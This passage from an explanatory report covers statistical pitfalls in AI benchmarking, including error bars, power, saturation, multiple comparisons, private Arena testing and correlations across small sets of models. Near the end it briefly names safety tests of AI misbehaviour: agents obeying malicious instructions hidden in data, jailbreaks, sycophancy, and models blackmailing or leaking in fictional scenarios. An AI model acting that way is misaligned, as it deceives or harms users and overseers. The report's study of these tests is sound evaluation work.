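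Counting repeated answers to the same problem as separate items makes confidence intervals too narrow for predicting performance on new problems. In Zhou and colleagues' study, each model had five runs on 99 problems, and treating the 495 results as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable, even with five runs per model.

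### Items that come in groups

Different questions can also overlap in what they measure. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong, so those questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

Clustered standard errors correct for this. For each pair of items in the same group, the analyst multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average and adds the product to the variance. If the model tends to get items in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In the extreme case where the model always gets a whole group right or wrong, each group counts as one item. If the items in a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

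Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models. The last column of this table shows how many independent items would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error relative to simple error | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 times | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 times | about 700 |
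| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 times | about 2,900 |

RACE-H, another reading test, has about a third as many questions as DROP but measures a model's score more precisely. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems in several languages, so translating them into more languages would add questions but little evidence about mathematical ability. These ratios apply to single scores. To compare two models, the analyst has to apply the same correction to the paired differences, and the effect may be smaller if both models struggle with the same passages.

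### Why the usual error bars fail on small tests

The confidence intervals described so far rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. The approximation is poor when there are few items. If a model gets all 20 items on a test right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which would mean that the model could never make a mistake.

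Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail. They simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items and known true success rates. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which analysts make by repeatedly resampling the observed scores, also did badly. Miller's clustered standard errors also fell short with few items.

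Two alternatives worked well for a single score. The Wilson interval, which uses a standard formula, never extends beyond 0% or 100% and doesn't shrink to zero width when a score is perfect. The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. For the model with 20 correct answers out of 20, both intervals start at roughly 84%. For paired comparisons on small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method because none of the alternatives they tested was accurate.

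Many important benchmarks are in this range. Bowyer and colleagues list MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions, and an AIME mathematics exam with 15 problems. With 100 items, using the wrong formula is a much smaller mistake than publishing no interval. The choice of formula matters more when a test has a few dozen items or scores are close to 0% or 100%, as they often are on safety tests for rare failures.

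Better intervals don't make a small test more powerful, however. They only show more accurately how little it can establish.

### How often past comparisons had enough power

Card and colleagues asked whether published comparisons of language systems were large enough to support the claims based on them. They focused on GLUE, a collection of language tests that was a standard benchmark before chatbots became common. From 14 papers on leading systems, they collected 119 accuracy comparisons, including 57 claimed as improvements on the best previous result.

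Most of the papers reported no significance test, and Card and colleagues didn't have the item-level answers needed to run one. But they obtained the answers of ten strong systems and used them to estimate how often two systems with given scores would agree. This estimate let them predict the result of McNemar's test, a paired test that uses only the items on which two systems disagree.

They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power, meaning at least 80%, and that about 51% would have been statistically significant. The problem was concentrated in the smallest tests, as these examples show:

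| Test | Items | Minimum detectable difference (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The average gain was smaller than the difference each test could reliably detect on WNLI, SST-2 and MRPC (the paraphrase test in the first section), but larger on the other GLUE tests analyzed.

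These estimates come from statistical models of agreement and typical gains, so the 46% is approximate. The systems were classifiers that normally gave one fixed answer to each item. Today's language models can answer the same item differently from run to run, so a test of the same size would often have less power unless evaluators averaged over several runs.

### Higher scores and smaller gaps

As models improve, the differences between them become harder to detect. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, compare a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81% with a rise from 98% to 98.1%. Both eliminate a twentieth of the model's errors, so they may be equally impressive. A few thousand items would be enough to detect the first, but Bowman and Dahl say the second needs about a hundred times as many.

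Detecting a difference one-tenth as large would take a hundred times as many items if the variance stayed the same, because the formula squares the difference. But models that are right 98% of the time disagree on fewer items, which lowers the variance, so Wang's rule of thumb gives only about a twelvefold increase. That rule still implies more than 150,000 items to detect a rise from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl conclude that benchmarks have to become much larger, much harder, or both.

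The gaps between leading developers have also narrowed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses ratings from the Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best models from the top four companies were about 97 points apart in the previous year's edition. In March 2026 they were 22 points apart, with Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481.

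On a chess-style rating scale, a model with a 97-point lead wins about 64% of head-to-head votes, and one with a 22-point lead wins about 53%. Detecting the larger lead with 80% power takes about 100 votes, and the smaller one about 2,000. A popular website can collect more votes, but the makers of a fixed benchmark would have to write twenty times as many items to detect the smaller lead.

Even very large tests can fail to separate models with similar scores. Stanford HAI reports that the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with over 12,000 questions, were within just over four points of each other in early 2026. Ten of them scored between 87.0% and 87.8%. At that level, Wang's rule implies that a lead of less than about 0.6 points is not statistically significant. The test can therefore distinguish the leader, at 91.2%, from these ten models, but it can't put the ten in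 order.

The gaps between top models have not narrowed on every benchmark. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use software tools, the top 15 models were spread over about 21 points. A few hundred items can be enough to tell models apart when the gaps are that wide.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) systematically studied saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the maximum the benchmark seems to allow. If the models are tied well below that maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better model could still outscore them.

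One study examined 60 text benchmarks, most of which had appeared in at least five reports by major developers. For each benchmark, it divided the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by an estimate of the gap's standard error, and converted the result, R, into an index equal to exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the two models are tied and approaches 0 as R grows. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which the study classes as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

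This doesn't show that the top models are statistically tied on 29 benchmarks. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items, so a test with 500 items counts as if it had about 22. Suppose the first model scores 92.5% on such a test and the fifth scores 87.5%. The index is 0.73, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With all 500 items in the formula, the index would be less than 0.001. When the researchers tried using the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% stayed in the same category among the study's five. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

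The index also can't fully separate saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. A very hard test where every model scores 5% could have a high index.

A benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the strongest factors in a model that included all the predictors. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows.

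Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. The 31 benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as the 28 with fixed options. Benchmarks with private test sets did no better than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, far too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were older.

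## When does adding benchmarks weaken a comparison, and when does it strengthen it?

If evaluators can use only a fixed number of items, spreading them over more benchmarks makes it harder to show that one model is better at a particular skill, but easier to show that it is better in general. The general comparison improves only if evaluators run both models on every benchmark. If they run the models on different benchmarks, or if someone chooses which results to publish, extra benchmarks can weaken the general comparison too.

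### Splitting 4,000 items

A simple model, invented here for illustration, puts numbers on this trade-off. Two AI models take B benchmarks with n items each. The true gap between them differs from benchmark to benchmark, with a standard deviation of t. The general gap is the average of the true gaps over all the benchmarks that the evaluators could have used. If they estimate it by averaging the gaps they observe, the variance of that average is

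variance of the average gap = t²/B + item noise/(nB)

The first term comes from the choice of benchmarks, and the second from the choice of items and the randomness in the models' answers. Since nB is the total number of items, spreading a fixed total across more benchmarks shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose the total is 4,000 items, t is five points, and the item noise is 0.444, as in Miller's example with one run per item.

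| Benchmarks | Items on each | Minimum detectable difference on each benchmark | Standard error of the general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 3 points | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 6 points | 2.7 points |
| 40 | 100 | 19 points | 1.3 points |

With one large benchmark, the evaluators can detect a three-point difference between the models in whatever it tests, but they learn little about the average gap across benchmarks. If one model is two points better on average, the other is still truly ahead on about a third of benchmarks, and the evaluators may have picked one of those. Adding items can't fix this, because even with unlimited items, their estimate of the average gap would have a standard error of five points.

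With 40 small benchmarks, the evaluators can estimate the general gap fairly well but can say almost nothing about any single skill. Splitting the items among more benchmarks would help little, because item noise already accounts for nearly two thirds of the remaining variance. Even 4,000 benchmarks with one item each would leave a standard error of about 1.1 points.

The table also makes the first two rows look better than they are, because it treats t as known. Evaluators with one benchmark can't estimate t. Those with four have only four gaps to estimate it from, so their 95% confidence interval must extend about 3.2 standard errors on either side instead of two.

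Splitting a fixed number of questions among more benchmarks helps more when the true gap between the systems varies more from one benchmark to another. If the standard deviation of that gap, t, is one point, as it might be for several tests of school mathematics, going from one benchmark to 40 reduces the standard error only from about 1.5 points to 1.1. Related benchmarks also help less than their number suggests. If t is five points and the 40 benchmarks belong to four families of ten, with the same true gap throughout each family, the standard error is 2.7 points, the same as with four benchmarks.

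Adding a benchmark doesn't weaken comparisons on the existing ones if it has its own items and its own budget. If evaluators with four 1,000-item benchmarks add 36 more of the same size, they can still detect a six-point difference on each, and the standard error of the general gap falls to about 0.9 points. However, they must collect ten times as many answers.

### Evidence from tests of AI agents

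Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, derive a very similar formula and fit it to data that include nearly 30,000 task attempts by 54 models on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They measure reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the squared correlation between the models' measured standing and the standing they would have across all similar benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds.

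For a fixed number of tasks, the projected reliability is 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 if they come from all nine. Under the projection formula, these figures imply that models differ about as much in their strengths on particular benchmarks as in general ability, and that spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks could not raise reliability above about 0.82.

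Both figures are projections from a fitted statistical model, and nobody has tested them by spending the same budget both ways. Hardy and colleagues also assume that all benchmarks are about equally informative and that setting up another one takes no extra resources. Robot researchers often need separate software and extra training for every benchmark, so they would gain much less from splitting their budget.

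Adding tasks to an existing benchmark helps far less. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.10. The main obstacle is that some models suit a particular scaffold better than others do, and each of the nine benchmarks has results from only two or three scaffolds. The reliability of a model ranking ranges from 0.15 to 0.84 depending on the benchmark, while a ranking of fixed combinations of model and scaffold has a reliability of at least 0.94. These benchmarks are therefore more reliable for a company choosing between two finished products for one kind of work than for a researcher comparing the underlying models.

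### When the models take different tests

The calculations for 4,000 items assumed that both models had scores on every benchmark. If instead each model has a score on each benchmark with probability f, independently of the other scores, then both have scores on a given benchmark with probability f². Out of B benchmarks, they share about B × f², so halving f cuts the number of shared benchmarks to a quarter.

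HELM, a shared evaluation project at Stanford University, has 16 core scenarios, which are roughly what other projects call benchmarks. Before HELM, the fill rate for these scenarios was 17.9%. At that rate, two models would share about 0.5 scenarios on average, and roughly 59% of pairs would share none. HELM raised the fill rate to 96%, at which two models would share about 14.7 scenarios, so a fivefold increase in testing produced nearly 29 times as much overlap. In the matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos analysed, which has 133 benchmarks and a fill rate of 23.3%, two models would share about 7 benchmarks.

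The square matters most when the number of benchmarks grows but the budget doesn't. Suppose evaluators test each model on 40 benchmarks of 100 items each, chosen at random from all those available, and compare two models only on the benchmarks both were tested on. The noise and t are the same as before.

| Benchmarks available | Fill rate | Shared coverage | Standard error of the general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
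| 40 | 100% | 40 | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 40% | 16 | 2.1 points |
| 170 | 24% | 9 | 2.7 points |
| 600 | 7% | 3 | 5.1 points |

In every row of this table, each model answers 4,000 items. With 170 benchmarks available, evaluators learn no more about the general gap between two models than they would from four 1,000-item benchmarks that both models took. With 600, they learn no more than from a single large benchmark. They also still can't detect a difference of less than about 19 points on any one benchmark, so they have lost precision on both the general gap and individual benchmarks.

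These are averages, and the number of shared benchmarks varies from pair to pair. An analyst can also learn something from benchmarks run on only one of the models, but this requires assumptions about how hard each benchmark is.

### How uneven popularity changes the estimate

In real score matrices, some benchmarks are much more popular than others. This raises the average number of benchmarks two models share, because models that take few tests tend to take the same ones. An analyst can estimate that number by squaring each benchmark's fill rate and adding up the results. If 33 of the 133 benchmarks had scores for 60% of models and the other 100 had scores for about 11%, the overall fill rate would still be 23.3%, but two models would share about 13 benchmarks instead of the 7 expected if every benchmark were equally popular.

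Some models are scored on many more benchmarks than others. This hardly changes the average number of benchmarks that two models share, but it makes that number vary widely between pairs. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only models with at least 15 scores. If benchmarks were equally popular, two models with 15 scores each would share fewer than two benchmarks on average, while two with 80 scores each would share about 48.

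The Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows how large this effect can be. According to Hardy and colleagues' counts of models per benchmark, about 37% of its cells hold a score, so the simple formula predicts a shared coverage of 1.3. But nine of the 54 models were tested on all nine benchmarks, and the other 45 on only about two each. Any two of those nine models can therefore be compared on every benchmark, while two of the others may have none in common.

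Release dates push some pairs the other way, and models from different years often share fewer benchmarks than the formula predicts.

Ranking several models on the same benchmarks requires more overlap than comparing two. If scores were missing independently, three models would share about B × f³ benchmarks, where B is the number of benchmarks and f is the fraction of scores reported. For the matrix of 133 benchmarks, that is 1.7, and four models would share 0.4. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found 42 models with scores on the same four benchmarks. That would be practically impossible if the gaps were random, so popularity accounts for most of the overlap in their data.

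### The benchmark lottery

A general gap between models is an average over some set of benchmarks, and different sets can put different models first. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 language models on every possible selection of tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different combinations of first, second and third place.

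They found similar results in other fields. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the model with the best overall score didn't come first on any single task in their comparison. Of the four rankings they show with one task left out, two have a different winner. On a collection of 19 image tasks, the rankings of 32 models on single tasks had an average correlation of about 0.6 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation was negative.

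Dehghani and colleagues counted every change in the models' order, including swaps between models with almost equal scores. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variations on the same basic design, so some of those swaps were probably item noise rather than real differences between tasks. The negative correlations on image tasks are harder to explain as item noise.

In terms of the 4,000-item model, a leaderboard that averages four tasks has a large t²/B. Adding tasks would reduce it, but only if the new tasks are a fair sample of what people care about. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, required a model to compare two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this favoured designs good at such comparisons. More tasks of the same type would have made GLUE's average more precise without making it more representative.

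### Many tests and a few false winners

The split-budget model involves one test of one average. Evaluators who test each benchmark separately also risk finding differences that look significant only by chance. At the usual 5% level, a test of two equally good models has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference. With 20 independent tests, the chance of finding none is 0.95^20, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false difference. False differences are equally likely to favour either model, so each developer has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant win to advertise.

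Leaderboards also increase the number of tests by comparing many models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, an analyst who tested every pair would find two or three false differences on average.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest of several corrections for running many tests, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each has to be significant at the 0.25% level instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of finding any false difference at or below 5%.

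The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and detects at least as many real differences. It uses p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 5% divided by 20, the next below 5% divided by 19, and so on. At the first p-value that fails, the analyst stops and treats that one and all larger ones as not significant.

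The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false differences among those the analyst declares significant, so it allows a few mistakes in a long list of findings. That may suit a researcher looking for weaknesses to investigate, but it is less suitable for claiming that one particular model beats another.

Stricter significance thresholds require more items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. A Bonferroni correction for 40 tests raises the threshold for a significant difference from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, so a benchmark needs about 2.1 times as many items to keep 80% power. Even without the correction, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few items to reliably detect a gap as large as the one observed.

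In one of Kotawala's examples, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B scored 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark with more than 10,000 items. One standard significance test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054. The gap is borderline as a single comparison, but if it were one of 40, it would need a p-value below 0.00125 to be significant under the Bonferroni correction.

Corrections can also change which neighbours on a leaderboard count as significantly different. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, compares nine models on MMLU. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant. The correction covers every pair, although the main results table lists only eight, because the analyst could have highlighted any of the others.

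In the example with 4,000 items, correcting for the number of benchmarks weakens small tests even further. The minimum detectable difference on each benchmark rises from about 6 points to 7 with four benchmarks, and from about 19 to 27 with 40. Evaluators need no correction if they decide in advance to test only the average difference across benchmarks, because that is a single test regardless of how many benchmarks it includes.

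Dehghani and colleagues recommend that the makers of a benchmark collection state in advance which statistical test to use. To test whether one model is better on average, an analyst can treat the gap between the two models' scores on each benchmark as one observation and apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the gaps by size. This test has little power with few benchmarks. With five, the result can't be significant at the 5% level even if one model wins on all of them, because when the models are equal, one of them will win all five by chance about 6% of the time.

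### Tests that nobody reports

All of these corrections require the analyst to know how many tests there were. Suppose a developer publishes five comparisons with a rival, and its best win has a p-value of 0.004. With five tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, so the win is significant. If the developer ran 40 tests and published only these five, the published numbers are the same, but the correct threshold is 0.00125 and the win is not significant.

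*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows that selecting datasets can make a poor method look good. The archive is a large collection of datasets for classifying sequences of measurements. Its maintainers invented a deliberately poor method, which throws away the first quarter of every sequence and applies a standard technique to the rest. By choosing 20 datasets after seeing the results, they could present it as better than the standard technique on all 20. They add that outsiders can't tell whether other researchers chose their datasets fairly, before computing any results, or afterwards.

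An archive with more datasets makes it easier to select only those that favor a method, because even a bad method will do well on some of them, by luck or because it suits their particular features. Making each dataset larger would remove much of the luck, but a method could still be truly better on 20 unusual datasets and worse on all the others.

Researchers can select favourable results without being dishonest. Dehghani and colleagues point out that researchers often leave out failed experiments to avoid bad reviews. In research on recommendation systems, which had no agreed benchmarks, they found papers that used the same data but different measures of success. In one case, the same methods swapped places in the ranking when the measure changed. An author who is free to choose the data, measure and settings may settle on a favourable combination without formally testing the others.

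### Private testing on the Arena

A developer can also select results on a single leaderboard by entering several versions of a model and releasing only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers on Chatbot Arena, as the Arena was then called, could test unreleased versions under anonymous names, see the ratings in private and then decide what to release. For January to March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

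A rating is partly luck because it depends on a limited number of votes. The version with the highest rating probably had good luck, so its rating will be too high on average. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where several of them work. One copy received a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

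LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can pick the higher-rated copy benefits from this noise. The intervals extended about 20 points on either side of each rating. With that much noise, the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would be overrated by roughly 20 points on average, which is close to the spread among the top four companies in March 2026.

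More votes reduce the bias. The operators estimate it at about 11 points after 50 private versions with 3,000 votes each, and expect it to disappear as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives much larger gains, but their paper reports the size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that this simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality between versions. They count only the luck as bias, because they consider helping developers find the best version part of a benchmark's job. This objection is sound, so their estimate is the better guide to the bias from luck. But even 11 points is half the gap between the first and fourth companies in March 2026.

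The operators first responded publicly that they publish a score only for the model the developer releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed by this response because it did not address the main criticism, which is that the developer can still choose which version to release after seeing all the scores.

A version can also be truly better on the Arena without being better elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts judged by a language model. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. The Arena's operators answer that ArenaHard has no human voters and doesn't represent the Arena. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about Arena ratings, but it suggests that developers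 with more Arena data have an advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them.

The Arena has its own version of the shared-coverage problem. It calculates ratings from votes between pairs of models, and it can compare two models that were never paired only if other pairings connect them, for example through a shared opponent. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the operators had officially retired only 47. A model that leaves early is never paired with those added later, so its rating relative to them depends more heavily on the assumption that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A will tend to beat C.

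LMArena (2025) changed its rules after the dispute. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the operators would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. They also promised a public list of retired models. New votes work like a replication, because the luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to them. Using only the 2,000 new votes would remove an 11-point bias, while keeping 3,000 old votes in the calculation would reduce it only to about seven points.

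Singh and colleagues had also asked the operators to publish the results of every version tested and to limit each developer to a small number of versions, such as three at a time. Arena's rules, last updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), include neither proposal. They apply the temporary label, now "preliminary", to any model with votes from before its release, however many versions the developer tested. Developers may still test several versions and withdraw them, and only they receive the private results, so readers of the leaderboard can't tell how many versions a developer tried before choosing one.

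## What can be concluded when only ten or twenty models have been tested?

With ten or twenty models, researchers can detect a very strong relationship between two sets of scores, but they will usually miss a moderate one or misjudge its size. Each model is only one observation when researchers test whether a benchmark tracks general capability, whether larger models do better on it, or whether it measures the same thing as an older test, so a small sample limits what they can claim about these questions.

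*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) studies whether more capable models make worse forecasts. For one forecasting horizon, it scored 28 models on about 330 questions, which gave about 9,240 results, but the correlation between capability and forecasting skill has only 28 observations, one per model.

Many benchmarks have results for fewer than ten or twenty models. In the survey *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025), 39.5% of the programming benchmarks from 2024 had results for fewer than 5 models, and 64.2% of those from 2025 had results for 5 to 20.

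### How uncertain a correlation is

A correlation runs from −1 to +1, with zero meaning no relationship. Most of the studies below use rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two measures. Fisher's method gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation r across n models. It converts r to a scale on which the errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

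Suppose the correlation across 18 models is 0.4. Fisher's z is then 0.424 with a standard error of 0.258, so its 95% interval runs from −0.082 to 0.930. Converting back gives an interval of −0.08 to 0.73 for the correlation, so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to a strong one.

The number of models needed to detect a true correlation with 80% power is 3 + (2.8/z)², where z is the Fisher transform of the correlation. For a correlation of 0.4, that is about 47 models.

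| Models | 95% interval around an observed 0.4 | Smallest true correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.31 to 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 18 | −0.08 to 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 26 | 0.02 to 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 47 | 0.13 to 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 | 0.28 |

The true intervals are slightly wider for rank correlations. Determining how many separate traits a group of benchmarks measures can require even more models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used 134 models and couldn't establish whether its benchmarks measured two traits or three.

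Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, found the same instability in real scores. The rank correlation between the Arena and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models they included. They recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) followed that advice with 15 models, and says only that 15 is enough to tell strong agreement from little or none.

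The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on how widely the tested models range in ability. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agree less about models with neighboring ranks than about the same number of models picked at random. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* page reports a median correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, though some pairs may share as few as five models. For a single pair with five shared models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.73 would run from −0.43 to 0.98. The median of many pairs is less uncertain, but Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Two benchmarks can therefore be highly correlated and still disagree about which of this year's leading models is best.

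### Related models

Fisher's method assumes that the models are independent observations, and they often aren't. Developers release one model in several sizes, and other people retrain it for their own purposes. Anthropologists have known about this difficulty, called Galton's problem, since 1889. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) explains that neighboring societies share customs through common history, so they can't count as separate evidence for a theory about customs.

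In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) built family trees for 156 language models based on the similarity of their outputs, and found that closeness in the tree helps predict benchmark scores. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the family of Qwen2.5-7B alone. Models from different developers can also be related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) confirmed from the models' weights that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is not independent of Meta's Llama 2.

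A standard formula estimates how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, applies it to questions generated from the same rule:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of observations, m is the average cluster size, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. This formula is for averages. For a correlation between two measures, ρ becomes roughly the product of the two measures' shares, because relatedness is misleading only if related models resemble each other on both measures.

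In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined 33 models from seven developers. After adjusting for capability, they found that differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the variation in one safety measure and 57% in another. With those shares, the 33 models provide only as much information about the correlation between the two measures as fewer than 20 unrelated models would.

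Some published figures overstate the loss for correlations across models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculates that 17 models that interpret images are worth fewer than three independent voters, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Shared errors matter for a majority vote, but in a correlation across models, a weakness that all of them share cancels out, and only the extra resemblance within families does harm. *Hidden Clones* did find some extra resemblance, with error correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family effect among 15 models.

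### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about safety benchmarks that depends on a correlation across models. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. The paper combines 12 capability benchmarks into one score per model, then calculates that score's rank correlation with each safety benchmark. The main results cover 26 chat models. A separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, gave broadly similar results.

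Applying Fisher's method to some of their correlations gives these intervals:

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral judgments | 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 | −0.06 to 0.64 |
| GCG | Resistance to automated jailbreaks | −0.28 | −0.61 to 0.12 |
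| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.84 to −0.38 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks are closely correlated with general capability. The evidence is good for ETHICS and TruthfulQA, but much weaker for benchmarks with correlations near 0.40, the threshold below which they call a correlation low. Discrim-Eval falls below that threshold, but its true correlation could easily be 0.6, so "half" is a rough count.

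The intervals are also somewhat too narrow because eight of the 26 models are different sizes of one model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5. Those eight run from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. A benchmark that separates a tiny model from a huge one might not track capability among the leading models of a single year.

### Four safety benchmarks run again

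Wang, Han and colleagues asked a more practical question. Can a developer who is choosing a model for an agent use one safety benchmark in place of another? They tested up to 22 endpoints, meaning particular model versions reached through a provider's interface, from nine developers. They ran four benchmarks with the official code and scorers:

- R-Judge shows a model 571 records of agents at work and asks whether each is unsafe.
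- InjecAgent tests, in 300 cases, whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads.
- AgentHarm gives an agent 44 harmful tasks with several steps.
- AgentDojo also tests hidden instructions, but only five models had results, too few to use.

They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA Diamond, using the same protocol for every model. They also collected three outside measures: success at simulated retail tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, and refusal of forbidden requests under three jailbreak templates.

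Two early results shrank as the panel grew. One was the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores, which was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model correlation is also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer's models are left out at a time.

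The other result was a correlation between R-Judge specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless, and avoidance of blackmail and leaking. To adjust for capability, the researchers ranked the models on specificity, avoidance and capability, subtracted from the first two ranks what the capability rank predicted, and correlated what was left. The correlation was +0.41 across the 18 models that had completed the three main safety benchmarks, and +0.37 across all 20 original models with the necessary scores. It fell to +0.23 when the researchers added five newer models, for a total of 25. This was below their stopping threshold of 0.30, so they ran R-Judge on no more models.

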